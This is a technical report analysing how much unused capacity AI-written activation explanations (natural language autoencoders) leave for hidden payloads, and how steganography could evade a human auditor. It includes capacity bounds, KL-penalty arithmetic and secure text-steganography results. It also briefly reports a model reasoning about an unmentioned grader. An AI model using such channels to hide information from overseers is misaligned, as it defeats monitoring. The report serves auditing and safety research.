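# Unused capacity in AI-written explanations, and how hidden information could travel in it

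## What is an explanation channel, and what does it mean for one to have slack?

For each token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. Activations contain much of the information a model has computed about a text, including information that never appears in its output, but a person looking at one sees only several thousand decimals. One way to make an activation understandable is to train another language model, an explainer, to describe it in words. The description is an explanation channel, which is the text through which information about the activation reaches the reader.

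Training an explainer requires a score, which usually depends on whether another model can use the explainer's text. The score determines only part of the wording. Auditors now rely on such texts, so it matters how much of the wording is left undetermined and whether it could carry hidden information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used these texts during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned.

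In an example from the same paper, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, processes a web page about a university event, cut off after the words "would like to raise awareness of". The activation at layer 24 for the final "of" is a list of 4,096 numbers. Given only this list, an explainer writes three short paragraphs: a student organisation is promoting Korean language and culture at an American university; the text is stating a promotional goal; the last words are "the awareness of", and something like Korean culture or language learning should come next. Another model, given only these paragraphs, outputs its own list of 4,096 numbers as a guess at the original. The explanation scores higher when the guess is closer to the original.

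Most of the explanation is right, but it names UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the passage mentions Cornell. These two names may be noise, or they may have helped the second model make its guess. We can't tell which from a single score for the whole text.

### The natural language autoencoder

This example is based on the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code, which in an NLA is English text. Designers restrict the code, traditionally by making it smaller than the input, because otherwise the network could simply copy the input (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

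Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, describes the system as three copies of one language model. The target stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text.

The verbalizer's fixed prompt asks for four or five snippets describing a vector. A model normally converts each token of its prompt into a vector, called an embedding, which it feeds into its first layer. At one marked position in this prompt, the verbalizer receives the activation instead, multiplied by a constant. (For open models, the developers' rule of thumb is to set the constant at about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the activation comes from, well above the length of a normal embedding. They suspect that the early layers change a large vector less, but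 they have not studied this carefully.) The verbalizer then generates text one token at a time at temperature 1, which means it draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Two runs on the same activation will therefore usually give different explanations.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) converts the vector at the last token into the estimate. Write h for the activation and ĥ for the estimate. Training minimises the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations and over the explanations sampled for each:

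L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 beforehand. They report results as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a system that ignores its input and always guesses the mean. Such a system gets an FVE of 0, and perfect recovery gets 1. If guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Because the FVE averages over a whole set of activations, some individual reconstructions can be quite bad even when the FVE is respectable.

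### The training recipe

Untrained copies of the target cannot do this job. The verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. The developers cut texts at random points, record the activation at the last token before each cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

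These summaries are unusual because the prompt asks Opus for the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One sample text, about a purge at the Korean court, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Its summary lists the formal chronicle style, the cabinet meeting the text is about to describe, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The developers concede that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they have not measured. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

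After that, the two models train together. Each step takes a batch of activations and samples a group of explanations for each one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from the explanations. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, and no gradient passes through random sampling, so it learns by reinforcement. Its reward is the negative of the reconstruction error (in practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative of its logarithm), and the update makes explanations more probable if they score higher than the rest of their group. For Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing used 256 activations per step, eight explanations for each, and 500 steps.

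Two constraints apply to the verbalizer. A penalty based on KL divergence discourages it from moving away from the word probabilities it had after the warm start, which keeps the prose fluent. Bazzani and Mossing give this penalty a weight of 0.01. Length is also limited: their explanations stop at 150 tokens, and those in the original work stay under 500. The original training used contexts longer than this limit, so the verbalizer could not succeed by copying out everything the target had processed.

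The warm start helps keep the explanations readable as well as the training stable. In some early runs without it, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. A good reconstruction shows that the text was enough to identify the activation, but the text may still describe it wrongly.

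With the full recipe, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, and the FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The FVE of an NLA for Google's open Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on sixteen H100 processors. A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, has an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text it trained on, according to its model card.

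A higher score does not always mean a more useful explanation. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests of usefulness over 12 training runs. All improved sharply in the first 100 steps, but two then declined while the reconstruction reward was still improving. One tested whether the explanation named a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer, and the other tested whether it indicated the period of an old book. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful to the reconstructor may have pushed out details more useful to an auditor.

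### Counting in bits

The room in a text can be measured in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit. Entropy extends this measure to any random choice. It is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually easy to guess. A choice among four equally likely words has an entropy of two bits.

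A toy verbalizer outputs one of four words: "asks", "inquires", "states" or "declares". The activation encodes whether a passage is a question or a statement, and the two are equally common. For a question, the verbalizer picks "asks" or "inquires" at random with equal probability, and for a statement it picks "states" or "declares" in the same way. Each word appears a quarter of the time, so the output has an entropy of two bits.

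Someone who sees only the word can tell for certain whether the passage was a question. That is one bit, and it is the mutual information between the word and the activation: the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With Z for the text,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The last term is the sampling entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the text once the activation is known. In the toy example it is also one bit, from the coin toss that chooses between synonyms.

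In a real NLA, the verbalizer has access to the target's processing only through the activation, so its explanation cannot have more mutual information with that processing than the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) derives this limit from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that information about a source can shrink but never grow as it passes along a chain. The limit does not apply to information unrelated to the target.

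KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

Suppose that after its warm start the toy verbalizer splits evenly between "asks" and "inquires" when the activation records a question. If later training shifts the split to three quarters and one quarter, the divergence is about 0.19 bits. The divergence is one bit if the verbalizer now outputs "asks" every time, and zero if nothing has changed. The penalty in NLA training is this divergence, computed for whole explanations instead of single words.

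### The prisoners, and slack

The standard example of hiding a message in permitted text is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices are held in separate cells. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape and lets them exchange letters only if he can read them, so the letters have to look harmless to him while carrying a hidden meaning. For example, the prisoners might have agreed before their arrest that "asks" means tonight and "inquires" means tomorrow. Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called steganography. Encryption hides only the content, so a warden who opened a letter in cipher would know that the prisoners were keeping something from him.

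In an NLA, the human auditor is in the warden's position. The verbalizer is the sender, and the receiver is the reconstructor or anyone else who gets hold of the text. The parallel is weakest at the prearranged code, which prisoners must have met to agree on. A verbalizer and a reconstructor could develop a convention during training, because they train together for hundreds of steps on one shared score.

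Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use "steganography" both for information beyond an explanation's overt meaning and for uninterpretable strings that the reconstructor can still turn back into the activation. Garbled strings would make any reader suspicious, but extra information in fluent English is harder to detect.

Slack is the information that an explanation could carry, beyond what its training score requires, without lowering that score. Suppose the toy's reconstructor gives the same estimate for either synonym, because its estimate depends only on whether the passage was a question. Then the choice of synonym is one bit of slack. If a longer explanation has ten places where either of two wordings would work equally well for the reconstructor, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interchangeable versions, and the choice among them can convey ten bits.

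Slack is a capacity for hidden information, and an explanation with a lot of it may well contain only the random word choices that sampling at temperature 1 produces anyway. Slack is also less sharply defined in practice than in the toy example, because two wordings of a real explanation rarely score exactly the same. Any figure for slack therefore depends on how large a drop in score one is willing to ignore.

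Design choices can increase an explanation channel's slack. The improved NLA of Bazzani and Mossing gives the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a pooled summary of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. The extra layers help the NLA bring out concepts represented in early layers, even without the pooled summary. But information in an explanation about the other 27 layers affects the score only to the extent that it helps reconstruct layer 24.

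### Explainers with other scores

An explanation channel can have slack even when its training doesn't involve reconstruction. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples with known answers. The questions concern hidden system prompts, yes-or-no properties such as whether a review is positive, and the tokens just before or after the activation. This supervised training ties the wording to reference answers more tightly than reinforcement learning does, but the later tests mostly count whether the answer is right. A bare "yes" leaves almost no room for other information, while a correct answer of a sentence or two can be worded in many ways.

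*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can answer correctly by recovering the surrounding text from the activation and relying on that text, which makes its scores hard to interpret.

The usual method for single neurons, whose activity is one number per token, comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). One model writes a short label for the neuron. Another model uses the label to guess how strongly the neuron fires on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. Any two labels that lead to the same guesses get the same score.

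The method has become much more accurate since. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports descriptions that let a judge model distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Even perfect scores on these tests would leave a choice among equally predictive descriptions, though a label of a dozen words allows fewer such choices than an explanation of 150 tokens.

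### What could fill the slack

A hidden payload is information that some reader can decode from an explanation but that is not part of its plain meaning. The payload may be about the activation being explained or about something unrelated, and finding it takes different tests in each case.

The first case is an activation payload. Suppose the toy example's activation also records whether the passage is polite, with polite and rude passages equally common. Training might tie the choice of synonym to politeness, so that "inquires" goes with polite questions and "asks" with rude ones, and likewise for the two words for statements. A human reader would put the difference down to style. The reconstructor, which is trained at the same time, could learn the connection and estimate the activation more accurately, so the reward would favour this word choice. The sampling entropy would then fall from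 one bit to zero, and the mutual information would rise from one bit to two.

A change like that is detectable. Swapping the synonyms at random makes the reconstruction worse, and the change itself raises the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer by one bit.

An outside payload is information unrelated to the activation. Suppose someone controls the random numbers that select the words and uses them to encode a message in the choice of synonyms, with code symbols that look like fair coin tosses. The choice of synonym doesn't affect reconstruction, so swapping the synonyms destroys the message without changing the FVE. Given the activation, each synonym still appears half the time, so the KL divergence also stays at zero. To detect the message, an auditor would need something other than these two measures, such as knowledge of the code or control of the sampling.

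So a test that rewords explanations and watches the FVE, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with paraphrases, can find an activation payload that the reconstructor uses, but it doesn't test for an outside payload. Similarly, reconstruction training rewards an activation payload whenever it improves the estimate, but it doesn't reward the verbalizer for carrying outside information. That information would have to enter through the verbalizer's weights, its prompt or the random draws.

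Both kinds of payload differ from mistakes. A payload requires somebody who can decode it, and it can sit in a text whose every statement is true, as in the toy example, where the polite question really was a question. A false claim misleads the human reader and may inform nobody. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat over training.

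The two can overlap. When the developers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on the right theme hurt more than removing an unrelated one. These trends were noisy, but "Loyola Chicago" may have helped to place the Korean event on an American campus, even though it is the wrong one. If a jointly trained reconstructor comes to rely on wording whose stated content is false, the pair has a private code. This is one reason to also score explanations with an independent reconstructor, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does.

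Explanations can carry hidden information without anyone intending to hide it, though the word steganography tends to suggest a plot like that of Simmons's prisoners. The reinforcement step raises the probability of whichever explanations scored above the rest of their group, whatever the cause. If synonyms that track politeness lead to slightly better reconstructions, they become more common, even if no part of the system represents that a human reader will miss the pattern. Outside payloads can also arise unintentionally, since a model's earlier training may leave a habit of word choice that could let someone who knows that history recognise the model.

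## Which differences between explanations does the training objective ignore?

An explanation z affects its reward only through the reconstructor's estimate ĥ(z) of the activation h. Two explanations that produce the same estimate therefore receive the same reward, however different they look to a person.

Explanations can also tie when their estimates differ. The activation and the estimate both have length 1, so the reward simplifies, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out:

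r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖² = 2 h·ĥ(z) − 2

The dot product h·ĥ(z) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The reward depends on the 150 tokens of text only through this number. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a vast number of estimates make the same angle with h and so get the same reward. Using the logarithm of the error doesn't change this, because equal errors have equal logarithms.

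The formula also has no term for truth. In the Korean culture event example, correcting "UC Berkeley" to "Cornell" would raise the reward only if it moved the estimate closer to the activation. Lek and colleagues reran the NLA recipe on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B) and used a judge model to check the explanations against the source texts, excluding predictions about upcoming text. Late in training, the judge rated 78% to 84% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source. That share had grown as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their NLAs. Neither team saw false claims decline, and the results may not conflict, since the teams used different models and judges.

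In one of the Qwen cases, the source gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The explanation gives three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Their surnames look a bit like Grizzell, and the resemblance may have helped the reconstructor.

### An early version of the problem

Researchers worried about this kind of reward several years before NLAs existed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Its predictor might contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera, even when the predicted video looks fine. The researchers wanted to train a "reporter" to answer questions about the information the predictor contains.

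One possible reporter translates the predictor's knowledge into words. Another works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If people label only the questions they can answer correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training, so they get the same loss, but only the first would reveal the tampering.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that rewarded the reporter when its answers were useful to another AI. In the most common version, the other AI had to guess the predictor's activations, which is nearly what an NLA's reconstructor does.

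ARC objected that the reporter could communicate a lot to the other model "by varying the phrasing and syntax of an answer without changing its meaning". The reporter could also use questions that people can't answer, because if nobody can tell whether an answer is right, the reporter can choose its answer according to a code. ARC thought such channels are essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions to the proposals that failed because of them.

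Some entrants proposed removing the phrasing and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still encode information in its choice among consistent stories, for example in what it says is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted the reporter's ability to do this as a further pessimistic assumption, because such a code may be too hard to compute. An NLA has a similar choice whenever it invents a detail that nothing else in the explanation contradicts.

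*ELK contest submission*, a prize-winning entry by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, suggested penalising the entropy of the reporter's output. This assumes that coded answers vary more than true ones, and the entrants conceded that it doesn't handle the harder case. The assumption can fail even in the four-word toy verbalizer. When training ties "asks" and "inquires" to politeness, each word still appears a quarter of the time, so the output has two bits of entropy with or without the code.

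ARC's argument was about what a reward permits in the worst case and did not involve a trained system. How much it matters in practice for NLAs depends on the warm start and KL penalty that NLA training adds, and on the reconstructor, which is far from perfect.

### What a perfect reconstructor would still ignore

The reconstructor stays fixed while it scores explanations within a training step, but it then learns from them. A difference in wording that doesn't affect its estimate now may affect it a hundred steps later, if the wording happens to correlate with the activation. Some ties are therefore temporary, and Lek and colleagues asked which ones would remain if the reconstructor made the best possible use of every explanation.

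An explanation rarely pins down one activation. The verbalizer could have written the same text for a range of activations, some more probable than others. Their average, weighted by probability, is the conditional mean, μ(z) = E[H | Z = z], where H is the activation treated as a random quantity. For any estimate u of length 1, the average loss over this range is

E[‖H − u‖² | Z = z] = 2 − 2 u·μ(z)

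The dot product is largest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), and then it equals the length of μ(z). So the best achievable loss is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

If a text fits two equally likely activations 60 degrees apart, their mean has a length of about 0.87 and the lowest possible average loss is about 0.27. At 120 degrees, the mean has a length of 0.5 and the lowest loss is 1. If the two activations are opposite, their mean is zero and the average loss is 2, whichever direction the reconstructor outputs.

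The training objective can therefore ignore information in an explanation, as Lek and colleagues illustrate with an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions on a flat map. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. The two remaining directions cancel out, as all four did, so the best loss stays at 2. The table adds two explanations to their example.

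| Explanation | Information | Length of the mean | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| "East or west" | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| "East or north" | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "East" | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

Suppose east stands for a favourable review, west for a hostile review, north for news of a rising share price and south for news of a falling one. "This is a review" would help a human reader but would not reduce the loss. "This is good news or a good review" contains the same amount of information but removes most of the loss. If the text already says it is a review, adding that the review is favourable takes the loss from 2 to 0, so the second detail gets all the credit, although both were needed.

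The objective would have the same blind spot even if the estimate didn't need to have length 1. The best estimate would then be the mean μ(z), with a loss of 1 − ‖μ(z)‖², and "east or west" would still not reduce the loss.

Lek and colleagues also explain the problem in terms of probability. Up to a scale factor and a constant, the reward is the log-probability of the activation under a model in which activations cluster around a single direction. This gives a lower bound on how much information the explanations carry, but the bound is loose when the text leaves two separate clusters of activations possible. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a text for helping to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. Under this reward, "east or west" scores about log 2 nats, which is the full bit.

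Real activations are unlikely to cancel this neatly. Most details probably shift the mean at least slightly, so the objective gives them some reward. But the reward depends on how much a detail lengthens the mean, which can be quite different from how many bits it contains.

The blind spot also limits what an auditor can learn from the FVE. An explanation could contain a hidden payload about the activation without changing the conditional mean. Rewording the explanation would then destroy the payload without lowering the FVE, just as it would with a message unrelated to the activation. Reconstruction training does not reward the verbalizer for developing such a payload or for losing one that is already there.

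### How much information a score requires

An explanation must carry some information about the activation to score well. Any further information the text could carry is slack. To estimate how small the required amount could be, we apply a standard formula from information theory to NLAs. The estimate below is original to this report, not a published measurement.

Take a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², and suppose that a description has to let a reader guess the number with an average squared error of D. The description needs at least

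R = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits

Roughly speaking, each extra bit can halve the typical error, which divides the squared error by four.

Now suppose that an activation consists of k independent directions like this, all with the same variance. The FVE is then 1 − D/σ², and the whole description needs at least

R = (k/2) log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits

An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance as error, so each direction needs ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. An FVE of 0.5 needs half a bit per direction, and 0.9 needs about 1.66 bits. When the FVE of the NLA for Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71, the requirement under these assumptions rose from 0.34 to 0.89 bits per direction. A verbalizer with a fixed length limit therefore has less room for other information as its FVE improves.

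Real activations can't have equal variances, though. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so with equal variances an FVE of 0.75 would require 3,584 bits. Lek and colleagues reached an FVE of about 0.75 on this model, and they capped explanations at 150 tokens in their evaluations. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so 150 tokens can carry at most about 2,580. Readable English carries far less, because that limit assumes every string of tokens is equally likely, including gibberish.

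A description needs fewer bits to reach a given FVE when some directions vary much more than others, because it can describe those and leave out the rest. Suppose that an activation has 4,096 directions and that 40 of them account for 80% of the variance, in equal shares. An FVE of 0.75 allows an error of 25% of the total variance. The shortest description omits the 4,056 minor directions, which adds 20 percentage points of error. The remaining five points can be error in the 40 major directions, which is a sixteenth of their variance. Each major direction then needs ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, for a total of 80 bits. If all the directions had equal variance, the total would be 4,096 bits.

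These 40 directions are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A serious estimate would have to start from the measured variances of a particular layer. Even then, the formula's other idealisations could make the estimate too high or too low. For given variances, the normal distribution is the hardest to describe, so activations that fall into clusters may need fewer bits than the formula gives. The formula also assumes an ideal code that describes a great many activations together, whereas a verbalizer describes one at a time, in something close to English, for a reconstructor that makes mistakes. So a real NLA probably uses more bits than the minimum to get the same score.

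In this invented case, an explanation would therefore need at least 80 bits, or about half a bit per token if it is 150 tokens long. This figure doesn't measure how much information a real explanation contains about its activation, or how much of its remaining capacity someone could use for a message.

### What the KL penalty charges for

Unlike the reward, the KL penalty depends on the wording. The penalty is large for wording that has become much more probable than it was under the reference model, the warm-started verbalizer.

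The penalty does not measure meaning, so a false claim that the reference would readily have written can receive a smaller penalty than a true one in unusual words. Keeping the reference's habits also adds no penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' warm-start summaries used short paragraphs with bolded topic headings, and this style persisted through the rest of training. If the warm start had put a hidden pattern into the wording, the penalty would have discouraged removing that too.

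The KL divergence that a new habit adds is easy to calculate. (This calculation and the bound below are again original, though they use only the definition of KL divergence.) Suppose the reference includes a phrase in an explanation with probability 2⁻ᵇ, and the trained verbalizer always includes it but otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. Every explanation with the phrase becomes 2ᵇ times as probable. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is b, so the divergence is b bits. For a phrase that the reference includes in one of every 1,024 explanations, the divergence is ten bits, and changing the relative probabilities as well can only increase it.

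To send a message M, the verbalizer has to vary its wording with M, because a phrase that always appears carries no message. Suppose that M is independent of the activation and reaches the verbalizer through, for example, an extra line in its prompt. Let π(z | h, m) be the probability of explanation z given activation h and message m, and let ρ(z | h) be its probability under the reference, which never receives the message. Averaging π over all messages gives π̄(z | h), the probability of z to someone who knows the activation but not the message.

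The divergence is the average of log(π/ρ), which splits into log(π/π̄) plus log(π̄/ρ). The average of the first part is, by definition, the information that the text gives about the message once the activation is known. The average of the second is another KL divergence. In full,

E[D(π(· | H, M) ‖ ρ(· | H))] = I(M; Z | H) + E[D(π̄(· | H) ‖ ρ(· | H))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so

I(M; Z | H) ≤ E[D(π(· | H, M) ‖ ρ(· | H))]

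In other words, a message that reaches the verbalizer in this way costs at least one bit of divergence for every bit it delivers.

Some codes incur a much larger penalty than this minimum. Suppose that M is a fair coin toss and that the reference produces "asks" or "inquires" with equal probability. Writing "asks" for heads and "inquires" for tails conveys one bit and incurs a penalty of one bit, because each word still appears half the time overall. Signalling heads with the one-in-1,024 phrase, and tails by leaving it out, incurs a penalty of ten bits for heads and almost nothing for tails, or about five on average. One of those five bits comes from conveying the message, and the other four come from the phrase appearing in half of all explanations, which an auditor would be likely to notice.

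The same inequality applies to a payload about the activation, provided that the reference's wording did not already depend on the detail being conveyed. M is then that detail (politeness, in the toy example), and H is the set of activation features that the reference does put into words. The penalty is the same, but this payload can offset some of it by improving the reconstruction.

The weight of the penalty determines how much a hidden detail must lower the error to offset it. Bazzani and Mossing used a weight of 0.01. If the reward is the negative natural logarithm of the error, one bit of divergence at that weight reduces the reward by about 0.007, so a hidden detail worth one bit would have to lower the error by about 0.7%. At an FVE of 0.75, that means reaching roughly 0.752. The real threshold may differ, since training code often rescales rewards within a group, but a small weight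 clearly leaves room for useful codes. An unrelated message doesn't lower the error, so training pushes against it, though only weakly.

This all assumes that the message affects the probabilities that the verbalizer's network computes. The outside payload in the toy example did not affect them, because it replaced the random numbers that select the words. The training code computes the penalty from those probabilities before the draw, so such a message leaves the penalty unchanged.

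The inequality still holds in this case, and computing the divergence conditional on the message would give the full divergence. But the penalty measures only the second term on the right of the equation, the divergence of π̄ from ρ, which is zero if the verbalizer still matches the reference. The message can therefore go unpenalized up to a limit set by the sampling entropy, because it can only replace random choices the sampler would otherwise make.

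## How many bits can hide in text whose statistics do not change?

If a hidden message replaces only the sampler's random choices, every word stays as probable as it was before. Cryptographers have studied this case since the 1990s because it would let Simmons's prisoners hide a plan in letters that match ordinary letters in every statistic. Such a text can hide at most as many bits as its entropy, and the best recent methods hide almost that many.

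### What counts as undetectable

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a letter and has to decide which of two probability distributions it came from. P_C is the distribution of ordinary letters, and P_S is the distribution of letters with hidden messages, averaged over all the messages and keys the prisoners might use. Cachin measured security by the KL divergence between the two, D(P_C‖P_S).

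Cryptographers call a divergence of zero perfect security, because the distributions are then identical and the warden can only guess, even with unlimited computing power.

A small positive divergence still limits the warden. Suppose that half of all letters contain hidden messages. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the warden's chance of guessing right is then at most

½ + ½ √(D × ln 2 / 2)

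For a divergence of 0.001 bits, the limit is about 51%. But divergence adds up across tokens. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, measured 0.00195 bits per token for an older method running on the language model GPT-2. Over 150 tokens that is 0.29 bits, which raises the limit to about 66%. A real warden might do much worse, since the inequality only gives an upper limit.

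The definition also depends on what the warden knows. If the auditor has the activation, the "ordinary letters" are the explanations the verbalizer would write for that activation. If the auditor has only the text, they are a much broader mixture of explanations for all sorts of activations. When training ties the toy verbalizer's synonyms to politeness, only an auditor who has the activation can see the change.

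Identical distributions are a strict requirement, and cryptographers often accept differences that nobody can find in a reasonable amount of time. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) applied this standard to hidden messages, and the 2009 journal version, with the same title, defines it through a game. The warden sends a black box messages to hide. The box either uses a secret key to hide each message in a text or returns an ordinary text of the same length regardless of the message. The warden knows the hiding method, the distribution of ordinary texts and the history of the correspondence, but not the key or which kind of box it is.

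The warden makes as many queries as time allows, then guesses which kind of box it is. The warden's advantage is how much the probability of answering "hidden" differs between the two kinds of box. The system is secure if every warden with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, which shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as the key gets longer.

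Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do. The journal version describes one-way functions and the ability to sample ordinary texts as both necessary and sufficient. Later work showed that one-way functions are not necessary by presenting a system that is secure without them, although it runs too slowly to be practical.

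The theorem also requires that the text leave some room for choice, because a sender whose every word is predictable cannot hide anything. Hopper and colleagues measure this room by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome, and require a minimum amount of it in every stretch of a certain length.

If one-way functions exist and an AI's explanations leave some room for choice, no efficient test of the text alone can catch every hidden message. An auditor who wants a guarantee would have to check something else, such as the code that samples the words.

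### Why the limit is the entropy

Suppose that a text could continue with any of four tokens, all equally likely. The choice among them can stand for 00, 01, 10 or 11, so it holds two bits. Now suppose that the four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is

0.97 log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

It therefore takes about four such tokens to hide one bit. The capacity is also uneven. The common token accounts for only 0.04 bits when it appears, and a rare one for 6.6.

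A sender could still hide two bits in this choice by using all four tokens equally often. But the three rare tokens would then appear 75% of the time instead of 3%. Cachin's divergence would be 1.76 bits per choice, and a warden who knew the usual probabilities would notice after a few choices.

*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, which is about compression. A compressor must use at least H bits on average to record the outcome of a random choice with an entropy of H bits, and a good compressor uses at most about one more.

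Texts with an entropy of 100 bits can't reliably deliver random messages of 150 bits. The hidden messages don't change the distribution of the texts, so a good compressor for ordinary texts would still store each one in about 100 bits on average. If the texts could deliver 150-bit messages, anyone could store 150 random bits in about 100 by hiding them in a text and compressing it. The theorem rules this out, because 150 random bits have an entropy of 150 bits.

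The same limit follows from the definition of mutual information. For a message M that is independent of the activation h, and an explanation Z made up of tokens Z₁, Z₂ and so on,

I(M; Z | h) ≤ H(Z | h) = Σ H(Zₜ | Z₁ … Zₜ₋₁, h)

H(Z | h), the sampling entropy of the whole explanation, is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. A secret key that the sender and receiver share doesn't raise the limit, because it changes which text stands for which message without making the text less predictable.

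A related inequality covers both kinds of payload:

I(Z; h) + I(M; Z | h) ≤ H(Z)

The first term is everything the explanation reveals about the activation, and the second is the outside message. They share the same capacity, so more of one leaves less for the other. In the toy example, the activation uses one of the two bits, which leaves one for an outside message. Once the synonyms depend on politeness, there is no capacity left for an outside message.

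### How close existing methods come

For a long time the limit was mostly theoretical. When Wang and Moulin studied schemes that hide messages without changing the distribution at all (*Perfectly Secure Steganography*, 2007), only a few existed. In those, the number of hidden bits per symbol fell towards zero as the texts grew longer.

Language models made it much easier to hide messages in text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from altering existing texts to generating new ones. Someone who hides a message by swapping synonyms in a finished text can use only the few words that have good substitutes. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a sender who generates the text can use every choice of token.

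Yan and Murawaki compared several methods on three language models. For each model and method, they generated 1,000 texts, each hiding a random 128-bit message. Every text began with the first ten words of a web page, and the sender could choose from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1, which is also the setting for NLA verbalizers. Their own method adapts range coding, a compression technique from 1979. The other three methods in the table, iMEC (2023), Discop (2023) and SparSamp (2025), also leave the token probabilities unchanged. The table shows hidden bits per token, with the share of the available entropy in brackets.

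| Model | Entropy per token | Range coding | SparSamp | Discop | iMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.93 | 5.93 (100%) | 5.74 (97%) | 5.58 (95%) | 4.16 (71%) |
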